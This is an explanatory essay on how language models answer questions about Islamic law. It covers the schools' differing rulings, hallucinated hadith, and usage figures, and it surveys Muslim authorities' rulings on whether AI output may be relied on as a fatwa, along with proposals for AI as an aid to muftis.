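# Language Models and Islamic Religious Rulings: Reliability, Authority and Differences Between Schools

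## Fatwas, schools of law and how language models answer

A fatwa is a qualified Muslim jurist's answer to a particular person's question about religious practice or law. Muslims have asked for fatwas since the first centuries of Islam, in person and by letter, and later by telephone, on radio programmes and through websites. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also asked language models, the programs behind chatbots. They ask, for example, how to make up a missed prayer, whether a divorce counts if the husband spoke in anger, or what share of an estate goes to a daughter. The models reply at once, in almost any language, and the replies usually read like a textbook. To judge a reply, a reader needs to know something about how jurists reach rulings and how language models produce text.

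### Where rulings come from

Muslims call God's law the sharia. Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the body of rules that jurists derive from its sources. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues' survey of 160 papers, *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, defines fiqh as "the human understanding of divine law". This definition leaves room for disagreement, because human understanding can err and two careful people can understand the same text differently.

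Sunni legal theory recognises four main sources. The Qur'an ranks highest, but by a common traditional count only some 500 of its more than 6,200 verses deal with law, and many of those are brief. It commands prayer, for instance, but does not specify how many cycles of standing and bowing each prayer has. Jurists turn to hadith for such details. These are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved, and each consists of a text and an isnad, the chain of people who passed it on. Scholars examine each narrator's memory, honesty and dates, then grade the report as sound, good or weak, and they class forgeries separately. Mouhoub (2026), in *Islamic Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot's answer should include the grade, because someone who reads an accurate quotation of a weak report without its grade may take it for firm evidence.

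The next source is consensus, the agreement of the qualified jurists of an age on a ruling. Where none of these sources settles a case, a jurist may reason by analogy, finding the reason behind a known ruling and extending the ruling to a new case that shares it. For example, the Qur'an forbids wine, and most jurists take intoxication to be the reason, so they also forbid narcotics, which no verse mentions. Jurists of the Twelver Shi'is, the largest Shi'i community, reject this kind of analogy and count human reason as a source instead. They also treat the teaching of the twelve imams as authoritative alongside the Prophet's, and have their own hadith collections.

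Over the eighth and ninth centuries, the followers of several leading jurists formed schools of law. A school, or madhhab, is a tradition of legal method together with the rulings its jurists have reached by it. Six schools are the most important today.

| School | Jurist whose name it bears | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi (Sunni) | Abu Hanifa, died 767 | Turkey, Central Asia, South Asia |
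| Maliki (Sunni) | Malik ibn Anas, died 795 | North and West Africa |
| Shafi'i (Sunni) | al-Shafi'i, died 820 | Southeast Asia, East Africa |
| Hanbali (Sunni) | Ahmad ibn Hanbal, died 855 | Saudi Arabia, Qatar |
| Ja'fari (Twelver Shi'i) | Ja'far al-Sadiq, died 765 | Iran, southern Iraq |
| Zaydi (Shi'i) | Zayd ibn Ali, died 740 | northern Yemen |

The schools share most of their texts but differ in how they weigh them. Malik gave great weight to the inherited practice of the people of Medina, reasoning that they had learnt it from the Prophet's own community. Al-Shafi'i held that an authenticated report from the Prophet overrides local practice. Two jurists can therefore agree that a hadith is sound and still reach opposite rulings without either making a mistake.

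Muslims call such recognised disagreement among qualified jurists ikhtilaf. Some theologians held that God has one correct ruling on each question and that a jurist who misses it after honest effort is excused and even rewarded. Others held that where the texts leave a matter open, every qualified jurist who reasons properly is right. On either view, an ordinary believer who follows a competent jurist in good faith has done what the law requires. But no school disputes that Muslims must pray five times a day or fast in Ramadan. A chatbot can thus mislead by giving one school's ruling as though all Muslims held it, or by describing a matter as open when the jurists agree on it.

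### The funeral prayer for someone far away

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) draws a set of test questions from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia of fiqh, a standard modern reference that sets out the schools' positions side by side. Its sample question is whether a man who learns that his uncle has died, and that relatives have buried him in another country, may hold the funeral prayer where he is, without the body.

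All four Sunni schools start from the funeral prayer that the Prophet led with his companions in Medina for the Negus of Abyssinia. The Negus, al-Najashi in Arabic, had sheltered Muslims who fled persecution in Mecca. The jurists agree that the prayer took place but disagree over whether it set a rule for everyone.

Abu Hanifa and Malik held that the prayer for an absent person is not prescribed, so the Hanafi and Maliki schools agree here. They explained the Prophet's prayer for the Negus as a special privilege that other Muslims cannot imitate. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal considered the prayer prescribed. They argued that two authentic hadith establish it, and that anyone who wants to restrict it to the Prophet has to bring evidence.

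The main disagreement is about method, specifically whether the burden of proof lies on the jurist who generalises from what the Prophet did or on the jurist who confines it to him. The same question would arise with any act of the Prophet, and more hadith would not settle it. The schools' main positions also leave out some views. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Taymiyya, himself a Hanbali, allowed the prayer only where nobody had prayed over the dead person at the place of death. Twelver jurists require the body to be present.

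A bare "yes" from a chatbot is therefore right for a Shafi'i in Jakarta and wrong for a Hanafi in Karachi. The user in Karachi has no way to see the error, because the reply may contain a genuine hadith and sound reasoning from it. Graders face the same difficulty. Marking the reply against a single answer key would measure agreement with the key writer's school, so Atif and colleagues recorded four reference answers to each question, one for each school.

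### From a school's ruling to a fatwa

The encyclopedia records each school's general rulings, meaning its established positions on types of acts. Atif and colleagues tested only these rulings and excluded fatwas, because a fatwa is more specific and depends on the circumstances of the case.

A fatwa applies a school's general rules to a particular case. On divorce, for example, a school's manual states which words end a marriage and what state of mind the husband must be in. If a wife asks a mufti, a jurist qualified to give fatwas, whether her own marriage is over, he will first ask what exactly her husband said, in which language, how angry he was and whether he had said it before. The mufti then decides which rule fits those facts, and may also consider local custom or the hardship that would follow. Because the fatwa concerns that couple, another couple who find it on a website and apply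 it to themselves may reach a seriously wrong conclusion about their own marriage, even though every sentence in it is correct. Unlike a court judgment, which a judge can enforce, a fatwa is an opinion that the questioner is in principle free to disregard or to check with another mufti.

Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's effort to derive a ruling from the sources. It requires mastery of classical Arabic, the Qur'an, the hadith and their grades of reliability, earlier points of consensus, and legal theory. Taqlid is a layperson's reliance on the ruling of a jurist or school. Most Muslims practise taqlid, much as most patients rely on a doctor. Twelver Shi'ism formally requires believers who are not jurists to follow the rulings of a senior jurist they choose, normally a living one. Some Sunnis, especially Salafis, distrust attachment to one school and want to see the verse or hadith behind each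 ruling, though in practice they too mostly depend on scholars to find and interpret it.

These distinctions also apply to chatbot replies. "The Hanafi school does not prescribe this prayer" reports a ruling, which a reader can check in a book. "In your situation you should not pray it" has the form of a fatwa. A reply that derives its own ruling from verses and hadith has the form of ijtihad, but no jurist has done the reasoning. All three can appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone. The objections that many scholars raise apply much more strongly to a machine's fatwa than to its report of what a school teaches.

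### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, the program computes these probabilities, picks a token (usually one of the likeliest), adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole reply x₁ … xₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

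P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

No factor in the product stands for whether the reply is true.

The numbers come from training, in which developers run the function over trillions of tokens from websites and books and adjust it slightly each time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A function that predicts text about Islamic law well must in some form contain much of that law, which is why the answers are so often right. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Many current models also generate lengthy intermediate reasoning before the final reply, which helps with problems that take several steps.

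Hadith show how the procedure goes wrong. In English translation, many open with a narrator's name and a phrase such as "the Messenger of God said", so a model has enough examples to learn the pattern easily. But the wording and number of a particular report in a given collection may occur only a few times in the training text. When the model hasn't learned these details reliably, the procedure still returns a probability for every token, and the program still picks one. The result is a sentence with the rhythm of a hadith, a famous narrator and a plausible number. Researchers call such output hallucination, meaning content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source.

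Small errors of practice may be harder to notice than invented scripture, which is the extreme case. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on an Islamic chatbot by its developers, gives an example from general use. In mid-2025 ChatGPT was still recommending that people wash their knees during wudu, the ablution before prayer. No verse, hadith or school of law mentions this, but it closely resembles the Qur'anic instruction to wash the arms to the elbows and the feet to the ankles.

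The same mechanism can hide disagreements between schools. If most of the training text on a question comes from writers of one school, that school's ruling becomes the most likely continuation, whichever school the user follows. Mouhoub argues that fluency in Arabic does not make a model reliable on Islam, since it may produce elegant Arabic while confusing the schools or attaching a false citation.

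In retrieval, a search program looks for passages relevant to the question in a chosen body of texts, such as the Qur'an, the major hadith collections and a fiqh encyclopedia. It may match exact words or compare numerical representations of meaning, so that a question about "anaesthetic" can find a passage about loss of consciousness. The program adds the best passages to the question the model receives, and the model generates its reply as before. Because every probability now also depends on those passages, the model is far more likely to quote faithfully than it would be from training alone. Some systems, including Ansari, let the model request further searches before it produces the final reply.

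The user mainly gains the chance to check the answer, because a verse or hadith number leads back to an existing text. The search can still miss relevant passages, since many people ask in dialect or modern Arabic about matters that the sources discuss in classical vocabulary. Mouhoub counts this gap among the main difficulties of the field. The model may also misread a passage or infer more from it than it supports. Somebody also has to choose the texts, and if the collection consists of Hanafi manuals, a Maliki user may get well-sourced Hanafi answers without knowing that this choice was made.

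### How many people ask, and what they ask about

The largest count comes from OpenAI, whose analysis of September 2025 to September 2026 found about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Of these, 45% were on Islam and 34% on Christianity. That is roughly 31 million requests a week on Islam, and the number rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha. Across all religions, 22 million requests a week concerned the study of religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

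These figures count requests, and one person may send dozens. Some people who ask about Islam may be non-Muslims learning about another faith, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks on behalf of smaller faiths how OpenAI recognises a religious request. The same doubt applies to Islamic law, which covers matters that look secular. A question about whether a certain mortgage is permissible could be classified as religion or finance. OpenAI's totals also do not show what share of Muslims consult AI about their religion, which only a survey of Muslims could measure.

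Evidence from Turkey is more indirect. Turks who wonder whether something is religiously permissible type its name into Google followed by "caiz mi". Koru (2026), in *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, charts two decades of these searches, which climb from the mid-2000s and begin to fall in the 2020s. People asked about shellfish, organ and hair transplants, particular banks and cryptocurrency. Koru guesses that the traffic is moving to chatbots. This is reasonable, but the chart covers only Google searches, and the fall could have other causes, such as a move to video sites.

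People turn to AI for religious answers partly because it is convenient. In Hyphen's *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, described AI as a quicker way to get religious questions answered. The article adds that a free tool is cheaper than a course and, for people who live where there are few Muslims, easier to reach than an imam. Religious bodies have begun to offer their own AI services. In November 2026, Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisations, launched one for questions about worship, daily affairs and fatwas, according to Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026).

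The best record of what people actually type comes from the assistant Ansari, which handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages between June 2023 and March 2026. Kadous and colleagues put its traffic at roughly 290 conversations a day, with peaks near 450 in late winter, when Ramadan fell that year. The average over the whole period is only about 140 a day, so the figure of 290 must describe recent use, and use has evidently grown.

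The team drew a random sample of 10,000 conversations and sorted them by hand into five groups. "Understanding" covered questions about the Qur'an, hadith, history, theology and language. "Practice" covered rulings, what is permissible or forbidden, and ethics in modern life. "Content preparation" covered requests for sermons, lesson plans and quizzes, and imams and teachers often asked for these. "Support" covered grief, anxiety and personal crises. The last group included greetings, feedback and off-topic questions.

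Questions about practice were about as common as questions aimed at understanding. Users asked what to do about anaesthesia while fasting, whether they could eat from a shared platter, and how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. The anaesthesia question shows how quickly a request for information can become a request for a fatwa. A jurist would want to know what kind of anaesthetic it was, how the doctor gave it, and whether and for how long the patient lost consciousness, because rulings differ on these points. Few conversations were about distress, but Kadous and colleagues thought them serious enough to write a rule requiring the assistant to give helpline numbers before anything else.

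In a separate count of 22,081 conversations, the software searched the Qur'an in 51.6%, hadith in 43.8% and the fiqh encyclopedia (a legal reference work) in 34.1%, but commentary on the Qur'an in only 3.2%. The model decides when and where to search, so these percentages are a rough guide to what users wanted.

Ansari's users chose an Islamic source of answers, an assistant whose instructions place it in the Sunni tradition, while users of a general chatbot may never have thought about whose ruling they will get. Ansari's users may also be more observant than people who put a passing question to ChatGPT, and they probably include fewer Shi'is and non-Muslims. They are a much smaller group too, with about 2,000 conversations a week compared with some 31 million requests to ChatGPT.

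## The view that a machine may not give fatwas

Some Muslim authorities hold that a chatbot's answer is not a fatwa, even when it is correct, and that nobody may act on it as one. The fullest official ruling comes from Dar Al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* answers a questioner who reported often taking religious questions to AI applications, and rules that Islamic law does not permit relying on them for a fatwa. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, is dated 22 September 2025 and carries the name of the Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, who also defends the position in an essay on family disputes.

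Put as premises, the argument is this:

1. A fatwa has to come from a person who has learning, moral integrity and a sincere intention, and who will answer to God for it.
2. That person must also understand the questioner's circumstances.
3. A machine has none of these things.
4. So a machine's output is not a fatwa.
5. A layperson who needs a ruling may rely only on a qualified person's fatwa.
6. So a layperson may not follow the output as a fatwa.

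Holders of the view often leave the fifth step unstated, but the prohibition depends on it, because without it the argument would settle only what to call the answer. The step is usually based on a verse that ‘Ayyad quotes in *Resolving Family Issues*, "ask the people of knowledge if you do not know". Sa'd al-Shathri, a senior Saudi jurist, explains that most Muslims cannot derive rulings themselves and so must ask someone who can. Ibn 'Abd al-Barr, a Maliki jurist from Cordoba who died in 1071, compared such people to a blind man who must trust someone else to tell him which way to face in prayer. He added that scholars agreed that laypeople may not give fatwas.

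The duty to ask also determines who is to blame for a mistake. According to a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection, the person who gives an ignorant fatwa bears the sin for it. Someone who follows a chatbot lacks the protection of a believer who follows a qualified mufti in good faith, because nobody took on the duty of answering.

### What classical jurists required of a mufti

Al-Nawawi, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1277, described giving fatwas as a weighty office and the mufti as an heir of the prophets who can still err. Dar Al-Ifta quotes his remark that earlier scholars called a mufti "signatory to the words of Allah Almighty". The Hanbali jurist Ibn al-Qayyim, who died in 1350, used the same image in the title of his work on muftis. He reasoned that if people honour those who sign documents for kings, a person who signs for God needs far more preparation.

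The conditions that Dar Al-Ifta lists come from Ibn al-Salah, who wrote a generation before al-Nawawi. A mufti must be a Muslim who is legally accountable (an adult of sound mind), honest, upright, alert and able to derive rulings. Nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if that person is capable of ijtihad. Social rank and sex do not matter, and al-Nawawi expressly admitted women, slaves and the blind.

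Two cases that al-Nawawi discusses show why a correct answer might not be enough. The first is a learned jurist who openly sins. He must act on his own reasoning in his own affairs, but other people are not allowed to follow his fatwas. The second is a layperson who has learnt the ruling on a single matter together with its evidence. Al-Nawawi recorded three opinions on whether this person may give a fatwa on that matter, and he preferred the strictest, which forbids it altogether.

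Ibn al-Qayyim transmits and comments on a saying, attributed to Ahmad ibn Hanbal, that a mufti should have five things. Intention comes first. The other four are knowledge joined to composure, a firm command of the subject, enough money not to depend on people, and knowledge of how people behave. Yusuf bin Sa'id, in a paper for a Saudi seminar on digital fatwas, also places sincerity and intention before knowledge.

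*AI Authority and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay from Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS), uses niyyah, or religious intention, to explain why Muslims might object to a chatbot when they have no difficulty learning about their religion from the radio. The essay attributes this distinction to a conversation partner. The difference is presumably that a radio carries words that a scholar chose and meant, while a language model composes its own. The essay takes its definition of intention from the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali, for whom it is a state of the heart that involves both knowledge and action, which a machine does not have.

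Islamic law calls answerability taklif, the condition of a person whom God holds to account. *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), an essay in the Indian magazine The Week, argues that people should not give AI authority over knowledge because it lacks both niyyah (intention) and taklif. Ahmadi et al., who examine the hadith on giving fatwas, also find that AI lacks intention, moral awareness and legal responsibility. ‘Ayyad likewise states that "AI does not bear the responsibility of a mufti."

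Early Muslims feared the responsibility of giving fatwas. In one report collected by Ibn 'Abd al-Barr, a man who had met 120 of the Prophet's companions in Medina says that each of them, when asked a question, wished another would answer it. In another report, the companion Ibn Mas'ud says that anyone who gives a fatwa on every question is mad. A chatbot that immediately answers nearly every question falls far short of this ideal of restraint, however good its answers are.

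Indonesia's religious affairs ministry also stresses that a scholar should have had a teacher. It holds that AI has no teacher, no sanad and no moral responsibility, according to Republika's *Kemenag* (2026). Sanad here means the line of teachers connecting a scholar's learning to earlier generations, like the line of narrators behind a hadith. Famuji et al. (2026), in *Shifting Religious Authority in the AI Era*, trace traditional authority to the text, face-to-face teaching and the scholar's piety. Al-Nawawi told students to avoid teachers who had learnt only from books, saying that such teachers misread and garble what they pass on.

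### The person behind the question

Ibn al-Qayyim wrote that a mufti needs two kinds of understanding. He must work out what actually happened from the available signs, and he must know what God requires in such a case. Only then can he apply the rule to the facts. Ibn al-Qayyim harshly criticized muftis who skipped the first step. He wrote that a man who gives everyone the rulings he finds in books, regardless of their customs, times, places and situations, does more harm to religion than a doctor who treats every patient in every country from one medical textbook does to their bodies.

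Custom matters because some rulings were based on it. Dar Al-Ifta cites al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist in Cairo, who held that continuing to apply such a ruling after the custom has changed is contrary to consensus. His examples include divorce formulas. A phrase that everyone in one city understood as ending a marriage may not mean that elsewhere or a century later, so a manual that accurately records the old ruling can still mislead a husband who uses the phrase today.

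‘Ayyad applies this to families. He argues that a question about whether a marriage is valid may follow years of disagreement, money trouble or worry about children, and that the couple may need mediation before they need a ruling. A scholar has to understand the person asking, not just respond to the words in the prompt as a machine does. ‘Ayyad fears that someone who reads that a divorce has taken effect will act on it immediately, and that a tool meant to inform people will help break up a family.

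Mustafa Abdel-Karim, a member of the Grand Mufti's senior advisory committee, said on television in July 2026 that AI is unfit to weigh jurists' opinions against one another or to issue a fatwa, even when it relays those opinions correctly. According to Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026), his reason is that a fatwa is personal and these tools do not grasp the questioner's situation. He compared religion to medicine, where nobody should rely on someone who is not a doctor.

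### Who forbids what

Dar Al-Ifta forbids relying on AI for fatwas but considers using AI permissible in principle. It judges each use by its purpose, on the maxim that a means takes the ruling of its end. ‘Ayyad accordingly lists permissible religious uses of AI, such as finding and translating texts, explaining terms, summarising scholarly positions and helping people to formulate a question for a scholar. In his view, a teenager who asks a chatbot a religious question has not necessarily done wrong, but should take anything serious to a qualified person. In a separate ruling, Dar Al-Ifta similarly forbade relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

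Abdel-Karim accepted AI as a research aid but rejected it as a substitute for scholars or a final authority on fatwas. In December 2026 the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, a body under the religious endowments ministry, took the same side. Shorouk's *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026) describes AI tools as neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for judging what the law is. Denying the tools official standing is a weaker measure than declaring it a sin to use them.

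Nahdlatul Ulama, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisations, reached its decision well before the Egyptian ruling, at a conference of scholars on 18–20 September 2023, according to *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, published by the Indonesian state news agency ANTARA. Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission that dealt with the matter, told reporters that Muslims may put religious questions to AI but that it is haram, or forbidden, to take the answers as guidance and practise them. His main reason, ANTARA reported, was that nobody can yet guarantee that the answers are true. He added that non-Muslims still produce the technology, which he said introduces a bias of its own.

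The conference recommended that the organisation's scholars and members build their own AI, with content from people who have the authority to give fatwas. This suggests that the objection was to who supplies the machine's knowledge rather than to machines as such.

Uzbekistan's official Fatwa Center is stricter, holding that Muslims may not even seek answers to religious questions from tools such as ChatGPT, according to Darakchi's *Can I get answers to religious questions from ChatGPT?*. Nahdlatul Ulama's standard allows a believer to ask a chatbot where to find the Hanafi ruling on a missed prayer and then look it up in a manual, but the Uzbek rule may forbid this.

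Muchlis Hanafi, a director at Indonesia's religious affairs ministry, said that Islamic learning involves context, method and wisdom as well as texts, and that people who need a ruling or fatwa should go to scholars and authorised institutions. Layli (2026), in *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama*, a blog post that summarises these remarks, goes further and argues that AI is not even a trustworthy source of information. Layli also worries that states could shape a religious chatbot's answers, which is a concern about official human muftis too. Kompas' *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Indonesian Ulema Council, the country's main council of Muslim scholars, announced a "digital jihad" to warn people against learning religion from AI without a teacher.

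None of these statements binds Muslims in general. The Egyptian, Uzbek and Indonesian rulings are fatwas or close to them, so a believer who trusts other scholars may follow them instead.

### The Twelver Shi'i form

In Twelver Shi'ism, the argument also rests on the layperson's duty to follow a senior jurist, called a marja'. According to the standard modern manual, by the Iraq-based jurist Muhammad Kazim Yazdi (died 1919), a layperson's worship is void if they neither follow such a jurist nor take the most cautious course. Many later jurists, however, accept the worship if it turns out to have been correct.

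Twelver Shi'ism sets stricter conditions than Sunni Islam does. The marja' must be a sane adult man and a Twelver, just in his conduct and capable of ijtihad in every area of law. Many jurists add that he must be the most learned of his time. He must also be alive when the believer first chooses him. Al-Nawawi, by contrast, preferred the opinion that Sunnis may follow a dead jurist, because a school does not die with its founder. A Twelver who comes of age today may not begin by following the greatest jurist of the nineteenth century, even with a flawless edition of his rulings. A machine that knew every ruling would therefore still not qualify as a marja'.

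Abu al-Qasim al-Khu'i, a leading marja' in Najaf who died in 1992, gave separate grounds for requiring expertise and for requiring faith and justice. He traced the practice of following a jurist to the habit, shared by all sensible people, of consulting experts. That habit requires only expertise and reliability, and people consult instruments as well as other people. He based the requirement of faith and justice on believers' conviction that God would not accept a leader of the community who lacked them. On this account the marja' is a leader as well as an expert, and a machine could at most replace him as an expert.

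The Twelver system nonetheless allows rulings to reach believers in several ways. Ali al-Sistani, the most widely followed marja' today, lets his followers learn his rulings from him directly, from a trustworthy person, or from his published treatise if they are confident the text is accurate. A chatbot that quoted the treatise accurately would seem to resemble the treatise, and its user would still be following al-Sistani. But if the chatbot mixed the rulings of several jurists or generated its own, the user would not be following any marja'.

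### If models stopped making mistakes

Greater accuracy would weaken some premises much more than others. Dar Al-Ifta complains that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to settled rulings, that they follow no sound method, and that the applications cannot assess the information they start from. The complaint about errors is fair. In *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine models answered correctly 67.65% of the time. But this complaint is about current technology. The Arabic ruling itself says that no program matches human flexibility "so far", and a model that never misstated the law would remove much of the ruling's case.

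A defender could reply that such a model still knows nothing. Ibn 'Abd al-Barr defined knowledge as recognising the truth by its evidence, so he did not count people who merely repeat a school's rulings as scholars. But this reply would also disqualify many working muftis, who pass on their school's rulings without deriving them afresh. Later jurists generally accepted such muftis because too few people could derive rulings themselves.

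Al-Nawawi's case of the layperson who knows one ruling is also less decisive than it appears. The usual reason for the strict opinion is that the layperson may not know of stronger evidence on the other side. That reason would not apply to a model that knew all the evidence. The warning against learning only from books was about errors, so it would not apply to an accurate model either, though such a model would still lack the personal formation that Famuji et al. have in mind.

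Whether a machine could meet the condition of moral integrity depends on the condition's purpose. It may protect people who cannot check a ruling for themselves but can see whether a mufti tells the truth, keeps his promises and refuses bribes. If so, a long public record of tested answers might do for a machine what a good reputation does for a mufti. Alternatively, the condition may belong to the office itself, because those who speak for God must live under God's law. In that case, no test result would qualify a machine to give fatwas.

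The rule about the learned sinner fits the first explanation slightly better. He may act on his own reasoning because he knows whether he reasoned honestly, while other people cannot be sure. But the language of prophetic inheritance and of signing for God fits the second. Classical jurists had no reason to choose between the two explanations, because in their time only people could give legal opinions.

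A machine has no intention, however accurate its answers are. This explains why it earns no merit by answering, but not why a person may not use the answer. A questioner cannot know a mufti's intention. If a mufti answers correctly out of vanity, he loses his own reward, but the people who prayed as he told them do not have to repeat their prayers. Ibn al-Salah's conditions, as Dar Al-Ifta lists them, do not mention intention either.

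The strongest part of the argument is that someone must be answerable for a ruling, and better models would barely weaken it. On many questions the schools disagree and no test can establish which ruling is correct, so even if a machine never erred, somebody would have to choose a ruling for the questioner and take responsibility for it. That choice is the weighing of opinions that Abdel-Karim denies to AI. A company that disclaims liability for its chatbot's output has not taken that responsibility, and Ayu Purwarianti, an Indonesian AI expert whom Layli cites, regards the user as the first person responsible.

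However, if a fatwa council reviewed a machine's draft and issued it under its own name, the fatwa would be the council's, and the council would be responsible for it. The premise therefore rules out a machine that acts alone but allows one that works under a mufti.

A model could know every rule and still have the wrong facts, so perfect knowledge of the law would not answer the premise about circumstances. Asking good questions would help. Al-Nawawi advised muftis to request details where the ruling depends on them, and allowed them to answer for one situation if they stated the facts the ruling assumes. A program can do both, and Dar Al-Ifta's muftis must sometimes work from a few written lines themselves, since it accepts questions by email.

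A mufti can do things that a chatbot cannot, or at least does not do now. He can call the husband in, notice that the wife is frightened, or refuse to rule until both families have met. ‘Ayyad cites the Qur'an's instruction to appoint an arbiter from each spouse's family when a marriage is in danger. Little of this matters when somebody asks whether eye drops break a fast, but nearly all of it matters in a disputed divorce. This premise is therefore strongest in cases where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

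### Books and fatwa websites

Muslims have long looked up rulings in manuals, and for about three decades on fatwa websites, usually without a mufti present. Critics of the prohibition can reasonably ask why consulting a chatbot should be worse.

Defenders of this view can argue that a reader who relies on a manual or a website's fatwa relies on a person who met the conditions, because a jurist wrote the manual and a mufti or institution put its name to the fatwa. Even then, al-Nawawi told muftis who answered from books to use only copies whose accuracy they trusted. A model's answer draws on many writers, qualified and unqualified, and no jurist has approved the result. Abdel-Karim likewise objects that specialists have not necessarily reviewed all the data behind these models, and that the models sometimes attribute opinions to scholars who never expressed them.

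Mistakes are also easier to correct in a book, because all its readers see the same text, and a scholar who spots an error can point it out for the publisher to fix. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, so someone able to recognise a wrong answer may never see it.

The form of the answer matters too. A chatbot's answer looks like a fatwa because it responds to the details of the user's own quarrel, whereas the reader of a manual knows that its rules were not written about his marriage. A website's fatwa archive falls between the two, and the objection is strong there. Someone who applies another couple's fatwa to himself makes the mistake that Ibn al-Qayyim condemned, even though a genuine mufti wrote the fatwa. If religious authorities tolerate that risk on their own websites and respond to it with warnings, they need a further reason to respond to the same risk from a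 chatbot with a ban.

Ibn al-Qayyim considered a man who owns one of the trusted hadith collections and wants to act on what he finds there. The man may act on a hadith, and even tell others, if its meaning is plain to anyone who hears it, but he must ask if it is obscure. A similar rule for chatbots would be a middle course. A Muslim could use one to recall how many cycles the dawn prayer has, which all the schools agree on and anyone can check, but would have to ask a mufti about his divorce. This is close to ‘Ayyad's own advice and much looser than the Uzbek rule.

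The prohibition most affects Muslims who have no mufti within reach. Al-Nawawi held that they must travel to one, and he exempted only people who could find neither a mufti nor anyone to relay the ruling. Most people who own a device that can run a chatbot can now phone a mufti instead of travelling, though one who speaks their language and follows their school may still be hard to find.

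## The views that allow machine help

In August 2025 Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta held an international conference in Cairo on training muftis in the age of artificial intelligence. The Grand Mufti, who heads Dar Al-Ifta, said in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* that he aimed to "harmoniously integrate artificial intelligence within the noble practice of issuing fatwas". Less than six weeks after the conference, he issued the ruling that forbids people to rely on AI for a fatwa. The two statements are consistent if muftis may use AI in their work but laypeople may not act on its answers alone.

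Many Muslim institutions now let AI do the searching, or repeat answers that scholars have approved, provided that a scholar remains responsible. A more permissive view is that an assistant that cites its sources may answer the public directly, because people will ask a chatbot anyway and many have no scholar within reach. Both views depend on the distinction between issuing a ruling and relaying one that a jurist has already given.

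### AI in the hands of muftis

A mufti with a hard question may have to read the manuals of several schools, the commentaries on them and decades of earlier fatwas. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa*, Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026) propose that Malaysian fatwa bodies use software for part of this work. The software would classify the legal question, search the texts of several schools by meaning and find comparable precedents. Scholars would then check the results and do the reasoning themselves. One of the paper's four authors works in the fatwa department of the mufti's office for Malaysia's Federal Territories.

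The proposal is based on a Qur'anic instruction to verify news from an untrustworthy source before acting on it. By this reasoning, an AI program is a source of doubtful reliability whose answers are useful if somebody checks them. Meerangani and colleagues add that the software must suit local practice, since most Malaysians follow the Shafi'i school and a model trained on mixed texts may not give answers consistent with it. They also report that Malaysian institutions have barely begun to use AI internally, so the proposal is still mostly a plan.

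Other writers set much the same limit. UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a page from a Malaysian university, permits AI in fatwa work as long as it never takes over the mufti's authority. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, recommends a partnership in which the mufti judges what type of ruling suits each situation. Utusan Malaysia's *Bolehkah kecerdasan buatan menjadi mufti?* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts AI as an aid for finding, organising and explaining religious information but flatly rejects the idea that AI can be a mufti.

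Iranian clerics have pursued the same idea. A research centre in Qom, the country's main seat of Shi'i learning, has been digitising hadith and legal texts since the late 1980s. In 2023 Mohammad Ghotbi, who headed a state-linked technology centre in the city, told the Financial Times that AI could not replace senior clerics but might help them issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days. This was a hope rather than a measured result. Such help raises little difficulty in Twelver doctrine, because a believer must follow a marja' whether the marja's staff found the relevant hadith by hand or with a program.

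Checking is the weak point of all these schemes. A mufti can open a book to confirm a quotation, but he will not easily notice an opinion that the search failed to return. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, conclude that language models help find and organise material but cannot judge the strength of evidence or reconcile conflicting opinions. They add that models cannot tell a definitive text from one open to interpretation unless the wording makes it explicit. An experienced mufti will see that the program has put a weak opinion at the top of its list, but a junior one with forty questions waiting may miss it.

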